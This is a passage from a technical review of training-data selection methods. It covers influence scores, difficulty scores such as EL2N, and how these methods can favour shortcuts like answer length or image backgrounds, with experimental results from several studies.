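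K-FAC was the best influence score for all four constructions, but its results ranged from 30% to 86%. BM25 scored 100% for reflexive pronouns, but this is little evidence that it detects grammar. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", and the researchers had identified the property by searching for those same words. Any method that retrieves sentences containing "himself" must therefore score 100%. With "anymore", the two sentences differ in "not", which also appears in many sentences without the property. This probably explains BM25's weaker result.

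The influence scores also relied heavily on exact words. Of the sentences K-FAC retrieved that had the property, 79% to 99% contained the query's key word, depending on the construction. A query with "himself" almost never retrieved a sentence with "themselves". This may be a flaw in the score, or small models may learn such constructions one word at a time. Removing the "themselves" sentences and retraining would help decide between these explanations.

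Developers who select data usually have good examples but no matching incorrect ones, so they cannot subtract one score from the other. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers and questions, but much worse results for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore". A selector that uses plain influence scores could therefore do worse than the results in the table.

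Some of the apparent errors come from the filters. In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter for questions found only 62% of the questions, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were questions. Each result also comes from a single training run, and influence scores can change when training is repeated.

### Facts and sentences that name one entity

The facts that Sindlinger and colleagues used were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a model on Wikipedia and considered the 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. Removing the sentences that supported the facts it had learned lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The test then used the 261 facts that the full model had learned but the model trained without those sentences had not.

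Among the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts, 66% named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. The best influence score for facts was TrackStar, but at most 26% of its top ten sentences named both entities. With a model trained on other public texts, the highest share was 35%.

About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, and most of these named a correct entity, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to gradient rescaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The four-token row of the table above shows the same pattern, which is the clearest case here of a score that depends on length. Other top sentences matched only the relation's wording. Depending on the setting, 4% to 9% stated the same relation about a different entity, and 2% to 13% contained a phrase such as "capital of" but neither entity.

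BM25 did worse than the influence scores on facts, but the subtraction put it at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 matched sentences on "France" and ignored "Paris". It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

The 66% figure is not an error rate, because sentences that name only one entity still teach a model which answers are likely in general, and they are far more common than sentences that name both. For example, a model that has read "Paris" many times is more likely to give it as the answer to a question about a city. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the passages in TrackStar's results contained at least part of the answer's name.

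The experiment's design is another reason for caution. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that named only one entity as well as those that named both, but they counted a retrieved sentence as correct only if it named both. Some sentences counted as misses were therefore part of the data whose removal made the model lose the fact.

### Testing indirect evidence by removing it

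The same issue arises with grammar. Many of the sentences K-FAC retrieved that lacked the target property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". A removal test could show whether such sentences matter.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran that test for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by influence on each phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that their filters had not identified as direct examples (about 2.5% of the data). They retrained the models from the same starting weights and tested them on sentence pairs they had not used in the ranking.

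The main comparison was with removing the same number of random sentences, matched for length and similar in word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than this control did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest.

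These results are strong evidence that the score did not merely match words. As measured by BM25, the influential sentences shared only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much vocabulary with the queries as the matched control did, but they were 4.7 times as likely, at the median, to meet some of the structural conditions in the filter for that phenomenon. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3.

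Some of the largest losses involved phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a further drop may reflect a change in some other preference rather than a loss of grammatical knowledge. The test pairs were also the same types as the queries, and the models had only about 67 million parameters.

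Even a perfectly accurate influence score can lead a developer to keep examples that teach a shortcut. If a model answers "English" to every question about languages, the examples that taught it this habit would score highly, and selecting them would strengthen the habit. A removal test can confirm that the examples influence the model's behaviour, but the developer still has to judge whether that behaviour is desirable.

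### A preference for short answers

The length audit in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* provides the clearest evidence that influence-based selection changes a surface feature. As mentioned earlier, it found that three influence scores favoured pairs with a short preferred answer. The study used 155,577 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human judgement of which was better, to train reward models. Each selector ranked the pairs by their estimated benefit for judging answers about science, mathematics and programming. The table shows the shares at 10% and 90% retention and the test losses of the trained models.

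| Selector | Shorter answer preferred, 10% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Shorter answer preferred, 90% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.739 | 41.7% | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.764 | 41.3% | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.023 | 40.1% | 0.619 |

In a random 10% of the pairs, the share was 39.9%, about half of TracIn's figure. Counting words instead of characters gave almost the same figures. The paper's main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but the audit shows a skew towards shorter ones.

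A reward model that always gave both answers the same score would have a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The losses at 10% retention are well above that, so the models were often confident and wrong. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from the skew to use length as a shortcut, leading to large losses on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. They also caution that the audit only describes the selected data. It does not show that length caused the original preferences, or that the skew caused the high losses.

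In the table, influence functions and TracIn led to nearly the same loss, although their selections differed by 23 points in how often the shorter answer won. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also repeated the selected pairs to fill the original number of training steps. At 10% retention, the model saw each pair about ten times, which can itself produce overconfidence.

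The study did not test why TracIn favours these pairs, but gradient size is a possible reason. As with the classifiers described earlier, a pair's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.12 when the model scores the right answer 2 points above the wrong one, and 0.88 when it scores it 2 points below. In this pool the longer answer usually won. A reward model that had learned to favour long answers would tend to misjudge the pairs where the shorter answer won, so those pairs would have larger gradients and more extreme raw scores.

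Each exception might be useful when added to the full pool, since it corrects the model's preference for length, but a training set that consists mostly of exceptions could overcorrect. The influence formula cannot capture this because it estimates the effect of changing one example while the others stay fixed.

### Learning a weight for each example

The researchers' own method avoids both the ranking and the cutoff. It gives every training pair a weight, which starts at 1 and multiplies that pair's loss. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how the loss on a small, trusted target set would have changed if each weight had been slightly different. This requires differentiating through the training steps themselves. Each weight then changes by

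w_i ← max(0, w_i − η·∂L_target/∂w_i),

where η sets the size of the change, and training continues with the new weights. Because the weights change together over many rounds, the method can respond to overcorrection, which a single ranking cannot do.

With the same pool and target, learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selector result, from TRAK with 90% of the pairs kept. In another experiment, the researchers mixed in 10,000 pairs that the data's owner had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and the weights of these pairs fell during training. A simpler version uses only 4,609 trainable parameters to calculate the weights from text embeddings. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion.

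The paper includes a theorem about a pool with a spurious feature. In a linear regression, half of the pool's labels contain an error of size δ that depends on an irrelevant feature, while a small target set has correct labels. An ideal selector tries every subset containing a fixed share (less than half) of the pool and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the target set. As the pool grows, this selector's expected error falls to zero. Training on the whole pool and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves an error of at least a constant times δ². The theorem assumes a perfect search, so it doesn't guarantee that the practical method will succeed.

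Learned weights can still rely on a surface feature if favouring it lowers the loss on the target set. If most of the preferred answers in that set were long, for example, favouring long answers could lower the loss even if length had nothing to do with quality. The simpler version can have the same problem because text embeddings can carry information about style and length. Learned weights can also overfit. In one experiment, the first few updates improved results on new data, but later ones improved only the target loss. The length audit covered only the selectors, so it does not show whether learned weights avoid the skew.

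### Replacing the query with a concept

A developer who wants to remove sycophantic or malicious training data has to express that aim as a query. Any particular query also contains incidental words, and the influence formula responds to those as well. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by replacing the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a(x) be the model's activations at one layer when it processes a text x, and let v be a direction in those activations that represents a concept such as "evil". The score is

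I_v(z) = ∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where the first gradient shows how each weight affects the strength of the concept in x.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence linked it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

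To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken arithmetic. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how malicious its answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the most influential examples from the insecure code dataset gave a malice score around ten times higher than training on the whole dataset, which scored about 1 out of 100.

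Two faster scores leave out the gradients. One is v·a(z), the strength of the concept in the training example. The other subtracts from this the concept's strength in the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. For 1,000 examples, they took 57 and 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence.

The score that takes the least compute, v·a(z), did best on real data, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the conversations raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but it also raised malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples with the safest v·a(z) scores gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. All of these malice scores are close to zero, so small differences between the methods mean little.

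A concept direction can itself include a spurious feature. Developers usually find such a direction by comparing texts that show the concept with texts that do not, and the two groups may also differ in tone. Suppose the direction gives a score of 0.8h + 0.6b, where h is harmfulness and b is bluntness. A harmless answer with h = 0 and b = 2 then scores 1.2, the same as a harmful answer with h = 1.5 and b = 0.

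The datasets in this study do not rule out that problem. In the published examples, the harmless opinions are hedged and neutral, while the harmful ones are confident and full of invented statistics. The harmless medical answers refer people to a doctor. A direction that mainly tracked confidence could separate many of these pairs. The right and wrong arithmetic solutions are similar in tone, and on that dataset v·a(z) sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. Kowal and colleagues attribute the failure to arithmetic being too different from the malicious behaviour they were measuring, which is also plausible.

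Concept Influence does not fully remove the effect of the query's words. It still needs a text x, and the researchers used the fine-tuned model's own most malicious answers. In the product (a_q·a_z)(δ_q·δ_z), the concept direction changes the error δ_q, but the inputs a_q still come from the words of x. A tester could measure how much this matters with paired edits, rewriting harmless answers in a blunt tone and harmful ones in a polite tone, then checking whether the scores follow the tone or the harm.

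## Difficulty scores and minority groups

An influence score needs a query, but a difficulty score uses only the size of the model's error on each example. Researchers developed difficulty scores for coreset selection, the search for a small subset that trains a model about as well as the full dataset does. Examples that a model learns quickly look redundant, so the usual advice is to keep the difficult ones. But an example can be difficult just because it breaks a shortcut that the scoring model has learned.

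### Five difficulty scores

Dharmasiri and colleagues compared five scores, three from a model trained on the whole pool and two from the embeddings of a pretrained model:

- EL2N measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training.
- Uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when the model considers every label equally likely.
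- The forgetting score counts how often the model learns an example and later gets it wrong.
- SelfSup groups the embeddings into clusters without using labels and measures each example's distance from the nearest cluster centre.
- SupProto measures each example's distance from the centre of its class.

EL2N comes from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. It is

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p(x) − y‖₂,

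where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and E is an average over several training runs. With two classes, it equals √2 times the probability of the wrong label. The difference p(x) − y is the output error from the last section, so EL2N approximates the length of the example's whole gradient if the rest of the network responds about equally to every example. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Paul and colleagues removed the half of the training images with the lowest scores, and test accuracy rose slightly.

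Paul and colleagues also proposed scoring examples by gradient length before any training, and reported that this beat random selection. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that the untrained score mostly followed a surface feature, the overall size of an image's pixel values. For a linear classifier, the gradient's length is ‖p(x) − y‖·‖x‖. Before training, the first factor is about the same for every image, so the ranking depends on ‖x‖. Neither this score nor pixel size alone beat random selection. The original result came from a software bug that loaded a trained network instead of an untrained one, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

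### Why exceptions look difficult

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a photograph of a place, with about 95% of landbirds shown on land and about 95% of waterbirds on water.

Suppose a partly trained model relies mainly on the background. Its log-odds for the correct label are b + c, where b is 3 on the usual background and −3 on the unusual one, and c is 2 for a clearly visible bird and 0 for one that is hard to see.

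| Picture | Probability of the correct label | EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, usual background | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Obscure bird, usual background | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Clear bird, unusual background | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Obscure bird, unusual background | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The score ranks pictures first by background, then by how visible the bird is. A selector that keeps the easiest half of Waterbirds would discard every bird on an unusual background, no matter how clear the picture is.

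Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this to happen. Let α be the share of examples that follow the shortcut, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious feature and the intended one. At the start of training, the model's response to the intended feature grows at the rate β_c/2, and its response to the spurious feature at the rate β_s(2α − 1)/2. The factor 2α − 1 appears because the exceptions pull the other way. If

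β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

then for some time every exception has an expected loss above log 2, the loss from guessing, and every other example has one below it. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. The proof assumes a very wide network in which separate parts process the two features.

Fazla and Hashemi also recalculated EL2N scores after removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds, and the scores changed considerably. This supports the claim that EL2N relies on the background, but they illustrate it with only two pictures. They also retrained the scoring model on pictures without backgrounds, so both the selector and the pictures changed.

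### Measuring the bias of a subset

To measure how strongly a label and a spurious feature go together in a dataset, Dharmasiri and colleagues define its bias level as

max over y and a of P(a|y)/P(a),

where y is a label and a is a value of the spurious feature. A bias level of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Waterbirds has these training pictures:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
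|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Water appears behind 95.0% of waterbirds but 25.9% of all birds, which gives a ratio of 3.67. The ratio is 1.28 for landbirds on land and below 1 for the other two combinations, so the bias level is the largest ratio, 3.67.

The bias level depends on the mix of classes as well as the correlation. If the dataset had equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of each were still on their usual background, water would appear in half the pictures and the bias level would be 0.95/0.5 = 1.90. The study balances the classes in its subsets as far as the data allow, so a subset's bias level is comparable with that of a class-balanced random draw, but not with the full dataset's 3.67. With two balanced classes, the bias level cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when a background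 occurs with only one kind of bird.

Urbancars-C contains 8,000 pictures of city and country cars. In 95% of them, the car appears with an object typical of the same setting; the rest are exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected 10% of the pictures using EL2N, a difficulty score. The bias level was 1.54 for the most difficult pictures, 2.0 for the easiest and 1.92 for a random draw. If the two classes are alike, the share of exceptions is 1 minus half the bias level, which gives about 23% for the most difficult pictures, 0% for the easiest and 4% for the random draw. The easiest subset had therefore lost nearly all the exceptions from at least one class.

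Uncertainty also ranked exceptions as difficult. The forgetting score did so clearly on some datasets and only slightly on others. The two embedding scores hardly distinguished exceptions from other examples in the more realistic datasets. The researchers conclude that these two scores are less likely to increase bias by accident.

The embeddings may still reflect backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds pictures that two image models treated as very similar because of their backgrounds, although the birds differed. A waterbird on land can be close to the centre of a cluster of land scenes, so SelfSup may give it a low difficulty score even if the embedding mostly reflects the background.

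Embedding scores are not always safe either. Selecting 10% of Waterbirds by SelfSup gave bias levels from 1.89 to 2.00, depending on which part of the ranking was kept, compared with 1.87 for a random draw. A level of 2.00 is the maximum possible with balanced classes, so at least one of the selected subsets must have lost a whole minority group, although Dharmasiri and colleagues describe these levels as similar.

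### Worst-group accuracy at 40% retention

Average accuracy can hide such a loss, since only 1.2% of Waterbirds training pictures show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among test groups defined by label and spurious feature, avoids this problem.

Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on subsets of ten datasets, using five selection policies: the most difficult examples, the easiest, those of near-median difficulty, a sample from every level of difficulty, and a random draw. They also tested a group-balanced draw, which takes equal numbers from each group where possible but requires knowing the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy when 40% of the data is kept and difficulty is measured by EL2N.

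| Dataset | Spurious feature | Random | Group-balanced | Most difficult | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMNIST | Colour of a digit | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| Urbancars-A | Background and object | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Urbancars-B | Background | 44.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| Urbancars-C | Object | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
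| MetaShift | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| NICO-spurious | Scene | 44.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a social group | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA | Gender, for hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the most difficult examples worked better than keeping a random sample on six datasets and tied on one. Keeping the easiest examples did worse than a random sample on every dataset except CelebA, as expected if the easiest examples mostly follow the shortcut.

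The three reversals differ in how average accuracy changed. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, it fell from 78.8% with a random draw to 61.5% with the most difficult examples, so those examples made the model worse in general. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, it fell less, from 88.8% to 84.3%. On both datasets, the group-balanced draw also had lower worst-group accuracy than the random draw, so weakening the correlation did not help by itself.

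On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, selecting the most difficult examples raised average accuracy from 93.4% to 94.9% but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. A developer looking only at the average would have chosen the less robust model. The CelebA figures seem noisy, however, because worst-group accuracy under random selection was 75.6% with 10% of the data kept, 58.9% with 40% and 73.3% with 60%.

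### Why a less biased subset can train a worse model

The benefit of difficult examples depends on how many the selector keeps. These are the worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds:

| Retention rate | Random | Group-balanced | Most difficult | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 73.2% | 26.5% |
| 40% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| 10% | 40.5% | 88.6% | 68.5% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 44.7% | 89.0% | 31.9% | 24.8% |

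When only 5% of the pictures were kept, training on the most difficult ones produced a less robust model than training on a random sample, even though selecting difficult pictures gave the lowest bias levels of any policy that did not use group labels. On MetaShift, this already happened at 10% retention, where training on the most difficult pictures gave 11.4% and training on a random sample gave 58.5%.

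The CivilComments result suggests a reason. A model trained on the most difficult 10% of comments had an average accuracy of 10.0%. The task has only two labels, so reversing all the model's answers would have given 90% accuracy.

A model can be this consistently wrong if the subset contains mainly exceptions to rules that are usually right. Suppose that insulting words correctly identify toxic comments in 900 cases out of 1,000, and the scoring model relies on them. The 100 most difficult comments are those where the rule fails, for example because someone is quoting an insult. A model trained only on those comments learns the reverse of the rule and gets the other 900 wrong. The subset may have little correlation between toxicity and social groups, but it has also lost the useful correlation between toxicity and insulting words. The reward models trained on short preferred answers may have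 overcorrected in a similar way.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of bias, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group, then chose the most difficult, the easiest, or a random sample. All three subsets therefore had the same level of bias. On Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, choosing the most difficult examples gave comparable or lower worst-group accuracy. Balancing the groups is therefore not enough if the examples chosen from each group are poor ones to learn from.

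Some difficult examples are poor because their labels are wrong. In the example with log-odds b + c, a clear landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird gets log-odds of −5 for the recorded label and an EL2N of 1.40, which is higher than that of any correctly labelled picture. If 2% of the Waterbirds pictures had such errors, those pictures would make up 5% of the most difficult 40% but 40% of the most difficult 5%.

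Removing the very highest-scoring examples can therefore help. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a few of them improved accuracy, and that the benefit was greater when they added wrong labels. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that, on two image datasets, ranking examples by EL2N gave similar results to a perfect ranking that removed wrong labels first. When Dharmasiri and colleagues excluded examples with the top 3% of EL2N scores, worst-group accuracy improved for the smallest subsets of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, although bias levels tended to rise.

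No cutoff on a single difficulty score can reliably separate wrong labels from rare but valid examples. People can check a sample of the highest-scoring examples to see which kind is more common. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend favouring difficult examples only if the subset is large enough that a model trained on it does at least as well as one trained on a random subset of the same size.

### Removing examples to break a shortcut

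Developers can also use difficulty scores to find the examples that teach a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) showed in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that a few difficult examples can be enough to teach one. They removed every MultiNLI example with a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 examples labeled "contradiction" in a training set of 191,504. They tested the model on examples with other labels that also ended in "never".

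| Training examples containing "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 most difficult contradictions | 1.04% |

The model soon fits the easy examples without relying on the added word "never", but the difficult ones keep affecting its weights until it learns to use the word. Some of the 100 most difficult contradictions may also have been mislabelled. Their content would then have pointed to another label, making "never" the most useful clue.

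The same study trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which only men wore glasses. Removing the most difficult 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% of them did not help. Glasses barely affected how difficult a photograph was, so the researchers could also reduce the classifier's reliance on glasses by removing the most difficult photographs from each class, without knowing who wore glasses.

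That method fails if the shortcut is strong. In Waterbirds, the most difficult pictures are mostly exceptions to the shortcut, and removing them would strengthen the correlation. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there and removed the most difficult pictures only from the groups that follow the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with the full dataset to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. A developer who does not know how strong a shortcut is cannot tell from an ordinary difficulty score whether to keep the most difficult examples or remove them.

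Fazla and Hashemi try to solve this by measuring two kinds of difficulty without group labels. They first train a model that gives the most weight to examples it already predicts well, which pushes it towards the shortcut. They then freeze that model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's output, so that the second model reduces the loss most by learning what the first one missed. An example's average loss under the first model measures its difficulty for the shortcut, and its average loss under the second measures its difficulty for the intended feature. The selector first takes examples with high shortcut difficulty, then fills the remaining places using the other score.

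These are the worst-group accuracies at 10% retention, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Full dataset | Random | Highest EL2N | Group-balanced | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| cMNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| Urbancars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

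The two-score method beat the full dataset every time and matched or beat the group-balanced sample on three datasets. The evidence that it separates the two kinds of difficulty is weaker. For the 100 Waterbirds pictures that scored highest on the intended feature, the scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with those from a model trained on the birds alone. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, so a rank correlation would be a better check.

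Training choices also affect these results. Training on the most difficult 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% here but 68.5% in the experiments by Dharmasiri and colleagues. Accuracy with random draws differed between the two by about as much, so worst-group accuracies from different studies are hard to compare.

Other methods select data by group or cause instead of difficulty. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers, and proposed keeping more examples from classes that are harder to learn. *Better than Balancing* describes using data attribution, the family of methods that includes influence scores, to find and remove the examples that contribute most to a shortcut.

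### The sexism-detection study

Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, tested pruning on a dataset of 8,272 non-sexist and 1,269 sexist texts. Some of the non-sexist texts are counterfactuals, which people wrote by changing a few words of a sexist statement to make it non-sexist. The researchers trained BERT on the data left after pruning and tested it on other collections, including EXIST, a set of social media posts. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

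| Texts removed | Macro-F1 on EXIST, 15% removed | Macro-F1 on EXIST, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.2 | 36.6 |
| Easiest non-sexist, by EL2N | 41.1 | 35.1 |
| Most difficult non-sexist, by EL2N | 58.5 | 61.1 |

Without pruning, the score was 40.5. Removing the most difficult texts from both classes also improved results on EXIST and on a second outside collection. Pruning 15% this way raised the score from 73.4 to 78.4 on held-out texts from the original dataset.

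The researchers searched for phrases closely associated with the sexist label, such as "women should", and found them mostly in sexist texts that were easy to classify and non-sexist texts that were difficult. The difficult non-sexist texts were often counterfactuals, not labelling errors, so pruning improved the results by removing examples that people had written specifically to break the shortcut. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that such small edits teach a model too little, and that removing them separates the classes more clearly.

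The higher scores do not show that the model relied less on those phrases. A classifier that never labelled anything sexist would score 34.4 on EXIST, so the unpruned model, at 40.5, probably missed most of the sexist posts. Sexist posts make up 48% of EXIST but only 13% of the training data, so a model that labelled more posts sexist could score higher even if it relied more on words about women. The changed class ratio alone cannot explain the gain, since removing as many easy non-sexist texts did not help. But removing non-sexist texts that closely resemble sexist ones could make a model more likely to label such texts sexist. Measuring how often each model wrongly flags harmless statements about women would test this directly.
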